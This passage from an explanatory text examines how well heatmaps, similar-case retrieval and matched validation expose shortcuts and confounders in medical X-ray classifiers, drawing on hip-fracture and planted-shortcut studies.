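The doctors also rated how useful each retrieved image was for interpreting the original case. The average rating was 2 out of 4, or "poorly useful". In a separate experiment, the group used similar cases to help diagnose spinal fractures.

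A search can accurately reflect how the network groups X-rays and still return matches that doctors find odd. This will happen if the network groups them by exposure or scanner. Changing the similarity measure to fit doctors' ratings, as Cabitza and colleagues suggest, could give doctors more instructive cases but hide how the network groups its images.

### Wrong labels and rare injuries

Some X-rays in the library have wrong labels, so a neighbour can mislead the user. If 5% of labels were wrong at random, the chance that at least one of five neighbours had a wrong label would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. In practice, errors are likely to cluster. If doctors tend to miss a certain kind of hairline crack, an X-ray with such a crack may have several neighbours that show the same kind of crack but are labelled "normal".

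The search can also help find labelling errors. Papernot and McDaniel looked for test images whose label contradicted a prediction with high credibility, and found handwritten digits and house numbers with wrong or ambiguous labels. A hospital could ask a radiologist to recheck stored X-rays whose labels differ from those of most of their neighbours, although this check would miss a cluster of X-rays with the same wrong label.

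Rare injuries cause a different problem, because the search always returns k images even if the library has no true match. If the library holds two examples of a patient's injury and the system shows five neighbours, at least three must show something else. In *Explainable Classification System for Hip Fractures*, Queipo-de-Llano, Ciurcau and colleagues left femoral head fractures out of their classes because they are unusual. For a patient with that injury, the system would show an example of a different fracture or of an intact hip, without indicating that it had no suitable class.

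Showing the distance between the user's X-ray and each neighbour, and setting a limit on it, would help, but only up to a point. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) looked for test images that also appeared in a collection of 1.85 million medical images. The cut-off was so strict that only about 1% of images sampled from the collection had a neighbour that close in the same collection. Even so, for types of medical image that look much alike, the search flagged the same view of different patients as readily as true duplicates. Front views of two wrists can be extremely close in an embedding even though only one wrist is broken.

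### Searches restricted to the predicted class

The hip system of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also searches only images with the predicted label, which can be no fracture, a fracture of the femoral neck or a fracture in the trochanteric region just below it. The system shows the most similar image with a text written for a typical case. To find that image, it compares the pictures themselves rather than the network's embeddings, using SSIM, the measure of structural similarity from the heatmap tests.

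The retrieved image can therefore never contradict the classifier. If the classifier calls a broken hip normal, the system finds the most similar normal hip, and the doctor sees a close match that seems to confirm the wrong result. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues warn that the texts about fracture subtypes may be unreliable, but they consider the general ones reliable because the images share the same label, which is true only when the classifier is right.

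The researchers report an accuracy of 96%, which is probably too high. Their test set includes 178 femoral neck fractures, but the whole collection had only 212 before they added rotated and brightened copies. Some test images must therefore be copies, and the training set may well have included other versions of the same X-rays.

A safer display would show the nearest fracture X-ray and the nearest normal X-ray side by side, each with its distance from the patient's X-ray. The doctor could then see how much closer one was than the other.

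### Finding the feature that made images similar

Neighbours usually share several features, and the display doesn't show which ones affected the prediction. Papernot and McDaniel examined a well-known error in which a network labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The ten nearest training images with that label showed seven Black and three white basketball players. Many also had a ball in the air, white clothing or a similar arm position. Any of these features could have led to the prediction.

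They then cropped the photograph to remove the ball, and the prediction changed to "racket". The nearest images with this label all showed white tennis players, many in white clothes with a raised hand against a green background. The crop supported what the neighbours had only suggested, that the ball mattered, although it also removed some of the background.

A hospital can check for scanner effects in the same way, by counting how often an X-ray's neighbours come from the same machine, but it should do this separately for each diagnosis. At the earlier example's hospital, the emergency machine took 400 of the 450 wrist X-rays with a fracture, so a search that ignored the scanner and returned only fractures would still draw 89% of its neighbours from that machine. Normal wrists are a better test because the emergency machine took only 100 of those 550 X-rays. If a normal wrist X-ray from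 that machine has mostly normal neighbours, about 18% of them should come from the same machine. If 90% do, the embedding probably encodes the scanner or something else about emergency patients. Researchers have found that hip X-rays cluster by scanner in this way.

Even then, the classifier's final weights might discard the scanner signal, as in the two-number example. To find out, the hospital can add the emergency machine's grain to X-rays of normal wrists from the outpatient machine and check whether their fracture scores rise.

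## Two hip-fracture models whose faults were found by testing

The hip X-rays that cluster by scanner come from the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. For *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues collected 23,602 of these X-rays, taken on 12 machines between 2008 and 2016. They also had records of the patients and of how the hospital had handled each X-ray, so they could check whether a model that seemed to detect fractures was detecting something else.

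### A network that recognised the scanner

The team used Inception v3, a network already trained to recognise objects in everyday photographs. They shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and used the network to convert it into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. They then condensed each embedding into ten numbers called principal components, which are weighted sums of the original 2,048, chosen to keep as much of the variation between images as possible. They trained only the final step, which turns these ten numbers into a score, on X-rays. The training set had 17,587 images, of which 572 showed a fracture.

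Badgeley and colleagues fitted this final step separately for 20 targets: fracture, five patient variables (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall), and 14 hospital process variables, such as the department, the scanner and the urgency of the order. The AUC was 0.78 for fracture, 0.79 for a priority order and 0.98 for the scanner's manufacturer. It was 1.00 for the scanner model, so the network could distinguish the two most common machines almost perfectly.

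The scanner was also the largest source of variation between the embeddings. X-rays from the same machine formed clusters, which split further according to whether the image showed the left hip, the right hip or both. The scanner model explained 59% of the variation in the first principal component and was the best predictor of eight of the ten components. Reducing each embedding to ten numbers therefore kept a lot of information about the scanner, but it discarded 32% of the variation, which may have included the traces of thin fracture lines. The team chose this quick method because they wanted to compare many models, so their classifier is probably far from the best that could be trained on these X-rays.

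Most of the patient and hospital variables were associated with fracture, so a network that could detect them could use them to predict fracture indirectly. A model given only the hospital variables, and no X-rays, predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89.

### Matching fractures with similar patients

A confounder helps a model only if it is distributed differently in fracture images and normal images. Matching removes that difference from the test set without changing the model. At the earlier hospital with two X-ray machines, the network that responded only to grain had an AUC of 0.85. To match by machine, a tester pairs each fracture with a normal wrist from the same machine, as long as any remain. The result is 100 pairs from the emergency machine and 50 from the outpatient machine. The network flags every image from the emergency machine, so it catches 100 of 150 fractures but also flags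 100 of 150 normal wrists, and its AUC drops to 0.5. A network that detected the break itself would do about as well as before.

Badgeley and colleagues matched on many variables at once, so they looked for the closest partner instead of an exact one:

1. They compared a fracture image with each normal image, one variable at a time. In Gower's method, which they used, a category such as sex counts as 0 if it is the same and 1 if it differs. For a number such as age, the difference is divided by the range in the data.
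2. They averaged these values to get one dissimilarity for each pair.
3. They gave the fracture image the normal image with the lowest dissimilarity and removed that image from the pool.
4. They repeated this for the other fractures in the test set, then ran the unchanged model on the fractures and their partners.

Suppose the fracture patient is a woman of 80 with a body mass index of 24, a recent fall and no recorded pain. In the data, age spans 80 years and body mass index spans 40 points. A woman of 76 with an index of 26, a fall and no pain has a dissimilarity of (0.05 + 0.05 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.02. A man of 40 with an index of 24, no fall and some pain has a dissimilarity of (0.5 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.70, so the woman of 76 becomes the partner.

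In the study's preprint, which has the same title, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) gave the number of errors. Each row of the table uses the same 207 fractures, and the threshold varies only slightly.

| Normal hips in the test set | AUC | Fractures flagged | Normal hips flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.78 | 74% | 26% |
| Random selection | 0.77 | 75% | 23% |
| Matched by age and sex | 0.76 | 78% | 34% |
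| Matched by all patient variables | 0.67 | 75% | 45% |
| Matched by patient and hospital variables | 0.52 | 74% | 63% |

The model flags about three quarters of the fractures in every row, but it raises more false alarms as the patients with normal hips become more similar to the fracture patients. With full matching, its AUC is no better than chance.

Matching by age and sex alone would have missed the problem, because the AUC fell only when the team also matched by body mass index, pain and falls. As a side effect, this extra matching evened out the odds of fracture between the two most-used scanners. Badgeley and colleagues think the hospital may send patients to different machines according to their symptoms, in which case matching by symptoms also partly matches by scanner.

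Matched normal hips may be harder to classify, since older patients have thinner bones and more worn joints. That could lower the AUC of a model that detects fractures, but should not reduce it to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.58, so the model may still respond weakly to the fracture itself. The interval may also be too narrow, because the 411 images came from only 186 patients.

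However, a model that combined the patient and hospital variables had an AUC of 0.87, and adding the image raised it to 0.91, so the image must have contained some information that those records lacked. That information could have been a trace of the fracture or a confounder that the hospital had recorded badly or not at all. Many records had gaps, which the team filled with estimates.

### Counting the same evidence twice

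A model that relies on confounders can mislead a doctor at the hospital where it was trained, even though its predictions there are better than chance. Suppose 3% of hip X-rays show a fracture and a recent fall triples the odds, raising the probability to about 8%. If the model has detected signs of the fall in the image, its score includes that increase. A doctor who reads the score as evidence from the bone alone and then adjusts for the fall will triple the odds again and wrongly estimate the probability at about 22%.

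Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor combining the image score with the patient's data, using a formula that treats the two as independent evidence. The formula reached an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together. The loss was small, and a formula is only a rough stand-in for a doctor. But a doctor can't correct for the overlap without knowing which patient details the score already reflects.

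### What a heatmap or similar cases might have shown

Badgeley and colleagues did not try Integrated Gradients or a display of similar cases on this model, so we can only infer what either would have shown.

A scanner affects contrast, sharpness and noise across the whole image, so IG would probably have spread the attribution over thousands of pixels, leaving a radiologist no specific place to inspect. Age would be even harder to detect as a shortcut, because thin bone and worn joints appear in the same part of the image as hip fractures. A heatmap centred on the hip could come from a model that detects the break or from one that estimates the patient's age. IG would have been more likely to reveal a marker at the edge of the image, where some of the same researchers had found confounders in earlier work.

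Showing similar X-rays might have revealed more, but only if each one was labelled with the scanner that took it. The embeddings clustered by scanner, so an X-ray's neighbours would often have come from the same scanner, and a doctor might have noticed the same name five times. The neighbours' diagnoses would have been less informative, because only 3% of the library showed fractures, and five images chosen at random would all be normal about 86% of the time.

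As in the earlier cosine example, even five neighbours with matching scanner names would not prove that the fracture score depends on the scanner. The Mount Sinai network's filters were learned from photographs, so a search of its full embeddings would return the same neighbours whatever the final step predicted. Matching names would still be a good reason to run a matched test of the score itself.

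### The Adelaide model under the same test

Badgeley and colleagues also applied matching to a hip model from Adelaide, which Gale, Carneiro and colleagues (2017) presented in *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks*. Its AUC was 0.99 on both a random selection of normal hips and the most fully matched set.

The Adelaide model had several advantages over the Mount Sinai model. Its training set included 4,861 fractures, more than eight times as many as at Mount Sinai. A preliminary network located the hip joint and cropped the image around it, which removed the edges of the film. The classifier then received 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, about 12 times as many as the Mount Sinai network, for a smaller part of the body. People had also checked some of the labels, whereas at Mount Sinai software had inferred them all from radiologists' notes. Badgeley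 and colleagues didn't test these differences separately, so they can't say which mattered most.

The Adelaide data also contained fewer variables to match. They didn't include the exact scanner models, so the test couldn't rule out a scanner shortcut. But the Adelaide model most likely does respond to fractures, because a scanner shortcut could hardly explain an AUC of 0.99 by itself. Even at Mount Sinai, where hospital variables were more strongly linked to fracture, a model given the image and all the recorded variables reached only 0.91.

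### Five radiologists and a second hospital

*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) compared the Adelaide model with five radiologists on 200 hips with a fracture and 200 without. The model had an AUC of 0.994 and the radiologists 0.969. At the chosen threshold of 0.62, the model missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm (sensitivity 95.5%, specificity 99.5%). No radiologist did better on either measure.

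The scoring made the gap look larger. Radiologists could answer "definitely fracture", "likely fracture", "likely not a fracture" or "no fracture", and only the first answer counted as detecting one. The researchers wanted to know how often the model could spare a patient further imaging, and a "likely" answer still leads to another scan. When the researchers also counted "likely fracture", the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985. The radiologists also lacked the clinical information about patients that they would normally have.

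Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then ran the model on 40 fractured and 41 unfractured hips from Stanford University Medical Center in California. The AUC was 0.980, not significantly different from the Adelaide result. But at the same threshold of 0.62, the model missed 10 of the 40 fractures, a sensitivity of 75%. With so few fractures, the true figure could plausibly be from about 60% to 86%, but even 86% is well below the 95.5% in Adelaide. The researchers concluded that the drop would make the system clinically unusable there.

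The AUC did not reveal this problem because it does not depend on the threshold. At Stanford, the fractures still scored higher than the normal hips, but many scored below 0.62. To catch over 95% of the fractures, the researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.0001, which reduced specificity from 100% to 87.8%. A hospital that buys such a model therefore needs confirmed cases of its own to set the threshold, even if the model matches its published AUC there.

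An explanation shown with each image would probably not have revealed the fault. When colours are rescaled, a fracture that scores 0.30 can look as brightly marked as one that scores 0.99. The lower-scoring fracture's nearest neighbours might all be fractures too. From both displays, a user could correctly infer that the model responds to the break, even though the software reports "no fracture".

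### What the audit found, and what its heatmaps added

The study also included an audit, a search for the kinds of case where the model fails. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure, with the hip model as its example. Auditors first define what the software is for and what harm it could do. They then map where errors could arise in the patient's care, collect the data and earlier results, test the model, and decide what to change.

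The hip auditors rated each risk from 1 to 4 for severity and for frequency to decide which to tackle first. A severity of 4 meant a possible injury or death, and a frequency of 4 meant several times a day. Liu and colleagues normally add a third rating, for how likely staff are to notice the failure before it does harm. The hip auditors left it out because staff could not easily detect most of the risks in the existing workflow, so the ratings would all have been similar.

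A radiologist then reviewed all ten of the model's errors and noticed that several involved unusual bones. The team searched the 400 images and found six hips with Paget's disease, which thickens and deforms bone, or with a badly misshapen femoral head. The model got three of these six wrong, compared with 2.5% of all the images. Six cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues present such findings as leads to follow up. A hospital could still reasonably have a radiologist check every patient with Paget's disease, regardless of the model's score.

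The model also missed a fracture in which the bone had clearly shifted, which a doctor would be unlikely to miss. The model's AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures, so this fracture probably scored higher than nearly every normal hip but still fell below the threshold.

The auditors did use Grad-CAM heatmaps, which tended to highlight the inner edge of the femoral neck. This edge forms part of Shenton's line, a smooth curve that radiologists check for breaks. The heatmaps often left out fracture lines on the outer edge, even when the model was right. In the missed fracture, the outer edge was plainly broken, but the displaced pieces happened to form a plausible curve along the inner edge. The researchers suggested the model may have missed the fracture because this curve resembled an intact Shenton's line, but said little can be concluded from one error.

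The heatmaps therefore suggested a reason for an error the team had already found by comparing the model's answers with the diagnoses. They did not uncover the problem with unusual bones or the shift at Stanford. Someone could test the Shenton's line idea by editing X-rays so that a displaced fracture does or doesn't leave a smooth inner curve, then comparing the model's scores.

A doctor could not safely have used the same heatmaps as a warning that the model was wrong. They often left the outer fracture line uncoloured when the model was right, so a doctor who rejected results for that reason would have rejected many correct ones.

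### The dispute over validation and explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021) that validation should come before explanation in health care. The hip models support this view. Testing the Adelaide model at Stanford produced an error rate that a hospital could act on, while its heatmaps provided only a hypothesis that still needs testing.

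Others have reached similar conclusions. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* summarises an article by Babic and colleagues, who call the false impression of understanding a model "ersatz understanding". *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* warns that people find it hard not to read explanations as causes. A doctor may then trust a model because its explanation fits what she already believes, or dismiss a useful one because its explanation conflicts with clinical knowledge.

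Ghassemi and Oakden-Rayner don't reject heatmaps altogether. *The medical algorithmic audit*, which they co-wrote, recommends heatmaps for exploring errors but treats them as weak evidence of risk when used alone. It also counts a correct answer as an error if the model clearly reached it by a flawed process, because such a model is likely to fail later. An ordinary accuracy test can't find these cases. The matched test at Mount Sinai revealed a flawed process in the model as a whole, but couldn't show whether it affected the answer for any particular patient.

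*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) argues that explainable AI is central to how people and machines work together. It calls explanation "our main tool against loss of control", which it says rigorous clinical validation alone can't prevent. A later version of the article calls explanation only "a useful tool".

The reply has some merit when a patient differs from those in the test set. A doctor can infer little from a sensitivity of 95.5% about how the model will perform on a hip with Paget's disease, and she would benefit from a warning that the case is unlike those the model was trained on. But the reply shows only that such a warning is needed, and a separate test must show that a given heatmap or set of neighbours provides it.

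Doctors' approval of an explanation does not test the model for faults, as an earlier experiment with the Adelaide model illustrates. In *Producing radiologist-quality reports for interpretable artificial intelligence* (2018), Gale, Carneiro and colleagues kept the fracture model fixed and trained a second network to write a sentence about each hip, giving details such as where the fracture was and how far the bone had moved. Five doctors rated explanations for 30 fractures on a scale from 1 to 10. SmoothGrad heatmaps averaged 4.4, the sentences 7.0, and both together 8.8.

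A radiologist judged that 98% of the sentences described the character of the fracture appropriately, compared with 78% of the original radiology reports, although the same radiologist had written the labels that the second network learned from. For location, the sentences did worse than the reports, at 90% compared with 99%. These ratings don't show that the fracture model based its score on the features in the sentence, because the second network could describe a displaced fracture correctly even if the score had come mainly from another part of the embedding. All 30 cases were real fractures, so the ratings also don't show whether the explanations would have helped a doctor reject a wrong diagnosis.

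### Confounders that nobody recorded

Validation is limited too, because testers can match only on recorded variables. If the Mount Sinai team had known only age and sex, the model's AUC would have stayed at 0.76, and they might have concluded that it detected fractures. Badgeley and colleagues note that the largest public collections of medical X-rays don't include scanner settings or hospital variables, so researchers who use them can't repeat the full test.

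Some confounders are also hard to guess. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained models on thousands of knee X-rays to predict things that can't be seen in a knee. According to NYU, the models could predict whether patients avoided eating refried beans or drinking beer. Diet may be associated with where patients live, which clinic they attend or how heavy they are, and some of these could affect the X-ray. If the researchers had labelled the same groups "arthritis" and "no arthritis", a heatmap over the knee joint might have looked reasonable.

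Standardising the images did not remove these patterns, ZME Science reports, and balancing the data or removing one confounder is often not enough because several are intertwined. Symptoms and scanners were linked in this way at Mount Sinai. Yapıcı lists patient positioning as another possible confounder in orthopaedics, because pain or a splint can change how a patient lies for the X-ray and so change the projection of the bone. Cropping the edges of the film would not hide that, and the hospital may have no record of how the patient lay.

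Explanations could help by suggesting what to record. If an X-ray's neighbours all show a leg turned at the same angle, a radiologist might notice the angle even though no database records it. Developers can also search the embeddings directly, for example with *SHORTKIT-ML*, a software framework built for this by Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026). They then need to test whether each suspected feature affects the model's score, for example by running the model on normal hips X-rayed at that angle.

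Testing a model at another hospital can expose a shortcut that nobody has identified, but only if the second hospital works differently. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a 2026 review, found that five studies claimed external validation after testing on a site from the same research project, with the same imaging protocol. Only nine studies, or 27%, used independent data, and eight of those used the same second collection. Externally tested models consistently had lower AUCs than those tested only internally.

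## Models trained on planted shortcuts

The Mount Sinai hip model is a poor test case for explanations because nobody could list all the confounders it relied on, so nobody knows what a correct heatmap should look like. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut themselves. They add a mark to the training images of one diagnosis, confirm that the network has learned to use it, and then check whether an explanation reveals the mark.

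Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models on X-rays of hands and knees with planted shortcuts. They asked whether explanations would help an engineer who receives a finished model discover that it relies on a hospital tag, if she had no idea that it did.

### A hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background

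One set of networks sorted hand X-rays into five stages of bone age, from infancy to after puberty. Another graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4, and a third identified dog breeds in photographs. The training sets held 12,282 hand X-rays and 5,778 knee X-rays.

The experimenters planted one of three marks in one class of training images: the letters "MGH" as a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. They marked the pre-puberty class of hand images and the grade 2 class of knee images. They trained each kind of model five times from different random starting points.

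A network trained on marked images may not use the mark, so Adebayo and colleagues used a spurious score to measure each model's reliance on it. They took unmarked images that the model did not assign to the marked class, added the mark, and calculated the fraction that the model then assigned to that class. If adding the tag to 100 such hand images makes the model classify 90 of them as "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. They counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as sound only if it scored below 0.1 for all three marks and every class.

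The experiment excluded models with intermediate scores, so it covers only models that relied heavily on the shortcut or hardly at all. A real fracture classifier might use a tag only to decide doubtful cases, which would probably be harder to detect.

The spurious score comes from editing images, not from an explanation, so an engineer who already suspected the tag could calculate it herself and would hardly need a heatmap. Heatmaps would be most useful for shortcuts she doesn't suspect.

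### Three measures of a heatmap

To score the heatmaps, the experimenters compared pairs of them using SSIM, the measure of structural similarity from the randomisation tests. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They used three measures:

- Known signal: how closely the faulty model's heatmap for a tagged image matches an ideal heatmap that colours only the tag. A high value is good.
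- Cause for concern: how closely the faulty model's heatmap for an untagged image matches a sound model's heatmap for the same image. A high value is bad, because an engineer who sees only untagged images would notice nothing unusual.
- False alarm: how closely a sound model's heatmap for a tagged image matches the faulty model's heatmap for it. A high value is bad, because the sound model would look faulty. A second version compares the sound model's heatmap with the ideal one.

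The results for IG with the tag were:

| Measure | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| False alarm, compared with the faulty model | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, compared with the ideal heatmap | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

On hand X-rays, IG coloured the tag when the model relied on it, so someone who knew about the tag would probably have seen it in the heatmap for a tagged X-ray. The ideal heatmap is also a strict standard, because a high spurious score proves only that the tag can change the prediction. The model may use the bones as well, and a faithful heatmap would then colour some bone.

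### Credit for a tag that the model ignores

IG also coloured the tag in sound models. The faulty models' heatmaps came closer to the ideal than the sound models' did, by 0.21 for hands, 0.06 for knees and 0.02 for dogs (the first row of the table minus the last). The difference for dogs is smaller than its margin of error, so a coloured tag there was almost no evidence that the model used it. On hands, IG separated faulty from sound models at least as well as the other three methods in the experiment (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation).

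Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that heatmaps are more likely to raise a false alarm than to warn of a faulty model, because the false-alarm values exceed the cause-for-concern values. I don't think the numbers support this conclusion. A similarity of 0.53 doesn't mean that 53% of sound models would raise an alarm. Two heatmaps of the same tagged X-ray may also be more similar because the same conspicuous letters appear in both.

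However, a larger experiment with photographs supports the basic finding. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a pale watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos, so it was a useful shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information. In the third, the training images had no watermark.

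The first group of networks learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on images with the same pattern and 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Clark and colleagues then divided the average credit per watermark pixel by the average credit per pixel in the whole image. For all five attribution methods, the ratio was around 2 when the watermark was present and around 1 when it was absent, whatever the network had learned.

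For IG, the presence of the watermark explained 70% of the variation in this ratio between the first two groups of networks, while whether the watermark had been a useful shortcut in training explained 2%. A user who saw IG highlight the watermark would therefore have learned little about whether it had been a useful shortcut.

The watermark received even more credit in the networks trained without it than in the others. Some of that credit was warranted, because the watermark lowered their AUC from 0.90 on clean images to 0.85 on images from the first condition. The second group is a cleaner comparison because its AUC was 0.89 with or without the watermark. Even in that group, a network might use the watermark's pixels to subtract it from the image, so some of the credit could accurately reflect the computation without indicating a shortcut.

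When Clark and colleagues inverted the coding of the same photographs, so that bright pixels had low values, IG's result reversed in the first two groups, with the watermarked area receiving less credit than it did without the watermark. The baseline image probably explains this, because an all-zero baseline is black under the usual coding and white under the inverted one.

The heatmaps were also compared without their plus and minus signs. As in the randomisation tests, keeping the signs might have made the groups easier to tell apart, but users often don't see them either.

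In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) obtained more encouraging results on chest X-rays with other methods. They added a mark (a tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting dark edge) to between 0% and 100% of the training images that showed an enlarged heart. They then measured what share of the mark's pixels fell among the strongest 10% of the heatmap, using only images where the mark changed the prediction.

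This version of SHAP, which gives credit to whole image patches, located the tag extremely well but did poorly on the thin lines. Attri-Net, a network that builds its own maps and bases its prediction on them, gave the most balanced results, but a hospital can't apply it to a classifier it already owns. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network used the mark. Sun and colleagues' study shows that not every heatmap method has this failure, but it didn't test IG, and no users looked at the heatmaps.

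### Why the heatmaps missed the blur

Even someone who knew exactly what to look for would have found little sign of the blurred background in IG's explanations. IG's known-signal value for it was 0.19 on hands, 0.17 on knees and 0.31 on dogs. For the tag, the value on hands was 0.67.

The black baseline image could partly explain this result, since much of the background in a hand X-ray is dark and would get almost no attribution. It can't fully explain it, because the plain gradient needs no baseline and did no better, at 0.21. A blur is also an absence of fine detail over a wide area, which a heatmap has no obvious way to display. Colour on the background would show the engineer which area affected the model's output, but not that its sharpness mattered.

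Differences in noise or sharpness between scanners resemble the blur more than the tag, so the good result for the tag is weak evidence that IG would expose a model like the one at Mount Sinai.

### Known and unknown shortcuts

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a visible shortcut the user already suspects, but can't reliably reveal one she doesn't. To confirm a suspicion with a heatmap, she has to choose an image that contains the suspected mark and explain the score for the class the mark predicts, and both choices depend on what she already suspects.

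Without it, she depends on luck. If 2% of a hospital's X-rays carry a certain tag and she looks at 50 heatmaps chosen at random, there is a 36% chance that none comes from a tagged X-ray. If one does, she still has to notice the tag and consider it important.

The other explanations in the experiment had the same weakness. One was TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user defines. The user collects images that show the concept, such as a wrist joint or a hospital tag, and trains a small classifier to recognise it from the network's internal numbers. TCAV then calculates whether shifting those numbers towards the concept would raise the score for the class. It exposed the tag and the stripes when the experimenters tested for them, but it missed the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. If the experimenters tested only the anatomical concepts a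 radiologist would choose, the faulty model looked sound.

Adebayo and colleagues also ranked the training images by their influence on the model's error for a given image. For a tagged hand, a faulty model's most influential images more often carried the tag too. Because the tag appeared in only one class, those images also had the same diagnosis more often, and the researchers warn that such agreement can create false confidence. Nearest neighbours would probably have the same problem. A tagged hand might retrieve five tagged hands, all labelled "pre-puberty", and the matching labels would reassure anyone who overlooked the tag.

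### What a similarity of 0.35 supports

The cause-for-concern measure covers the case where the shortcut is unknown, and here the evidence against IG is too weak to fully support the paper's conclusion. A high value means that faulty and sound models produce nearly the same heatmaps. Guided Backpropagation's value on hands was 0.75, which suggests that they do. IG's was 0.35, which is weak similarity on the experimenters' scale, so its heatmaps differed considerably between faulty and sound models even though no tag was present.

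The difference may not have come from the shortcut. Two sound models trained from different starting points can also produce different heatmaps, as they did in the chest X-ray tests by Arun and colleagues. The planted-shortcut study's tables compare faulty models only with sound ones, so they don't show how much of the difference would have appeared without the shortcut.

For the blur, the value on hands was even lower, at 0.24, although IG showed the blur less well than it showed the tag. So a heatmap can look different without pointing to the cause. The engineer in the story also has only one model, so she can't compare its heatmap with a sound model's.

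The measure also assumes both that the engineer doesn't suspect the tag and that she never sees an image with one. In practice, she might well see a tagged X-ray without having been warned. Only an experiment with people can show whether she would then notice the problem.

### Two hundred people judge a model

Adebayo and colleagues ran such an experiment with 200 participants, who rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The experimenters told one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and told the other nothing. Participants saw either the predictions alone or the predictions with SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores or influential training images. The table gives the median ratings.

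| Explanation | Not told: sound model | Not told: faulty model | Told: sound model | Told: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had been warned about possible shortcuts and saw TCAV scores gave the faulty model a median rating below the middle of the scale. The paper therefore concludes that none of the methods is effective for people who haven't been warned. Its abstract calls explanations ineffective for unknown shortcuts, without the "may be" used in its title.

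But the uninformed participants rated the faulty model lower when they saw an explanation. Their median rating was 4 without one and 3 with any of the three types, and the paper marks all three results as statistically significant. The sound model's rating stayed at 4 with SmoothGrad or TCAV, so participants became more doubtful only of the faulty model. Influential images lowered the sound model's rating too, which suggests that they made participants more suspicious in general rather than helping them detect the fault.

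Heatmaps and concept scores seem to have made unwarned users somewhat less willing to recommend a faulty model, but not willing to reject it. That hesitation could help a hospital that would otherwise install the product unexamined, if it led to a proper test, but it wouldn't be enough as the only safeguard.

Even this modest effect is uncertain. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and for SmoothGrad the same gap between medians of 3 and 4 was significant among participants who hadn't been told but not among those who had. In the told group, participants without an explanation preferred the faulty model, with medians of 4 and 3. Its predictions may have happened to look better, or one-point differences may easily arise by chance.

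The study's setting also differs from a radiology department. The participants judged the dog-breed model, not the bone-age or knee model. Of these participants, 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, 50 were very familiar with the field, and 99 had little or no familiarity with it. The experimenters didn't recruit them as clinicians, and none of them saw IG heatmaps or nearest neighbours. A radiologist knows which marks belong on an X-ray, so she might spot a coloured tag more readily, but she might also be so used to tags that she ignores it.

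### A classifier that reads heatmaps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, challenged these conclusions by replacing the human viewer with a machine. If the explanations contain any trace of the shortcut, a second classifier should be able to learn to recognise it. The method works as follows:

1. Train 100 models on images with a planted mark and 100 on clean images, and check that each relies on the mark or ignores it as intended.
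2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind, and label each explanation "faulty" or "sound" according to the model it came from.
3. Train a classifier to predict these labels from the explanations alone.
4. Test it on explanations of new images from the remaining 30 models of each kind.

The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy in the last step. A score of 50% is chance level, meaning the explanations contain nothing the classifier can use. In theory, the lowest error the classifier could reach could be used to calculate the overlap between the two sets of explanations in bits. The classifiers in the experiments weren't accurate enough for that calculation, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

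The heatmaps came from Integrated Gradients, and the images came from dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of simple computer-generated images. The planted mark was a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image.

| Planted mark | IG, dSprites | Influential images, dSprites | IG, 3dshapes | Influential images, 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% | 89% | 100% | 68% |
| Stripe | 83% | 88% | 99.6% | 87% |
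| Noise | 72% | 80% | 98.7% | 70% |

A third kind of explanation, which estimates the concepts a network has learned, scored between 57% and 74%. All of these results are above chance. On 3dshapes, the classifier distinguished the two kinds of model almost perfectly from IG heatmaps, even when the image had no planted mark and belonged to a class that the mark didn't predict. Cardozo and colleagues point out that people looking at those heatmaps would see no obvious sign of a shortcut.

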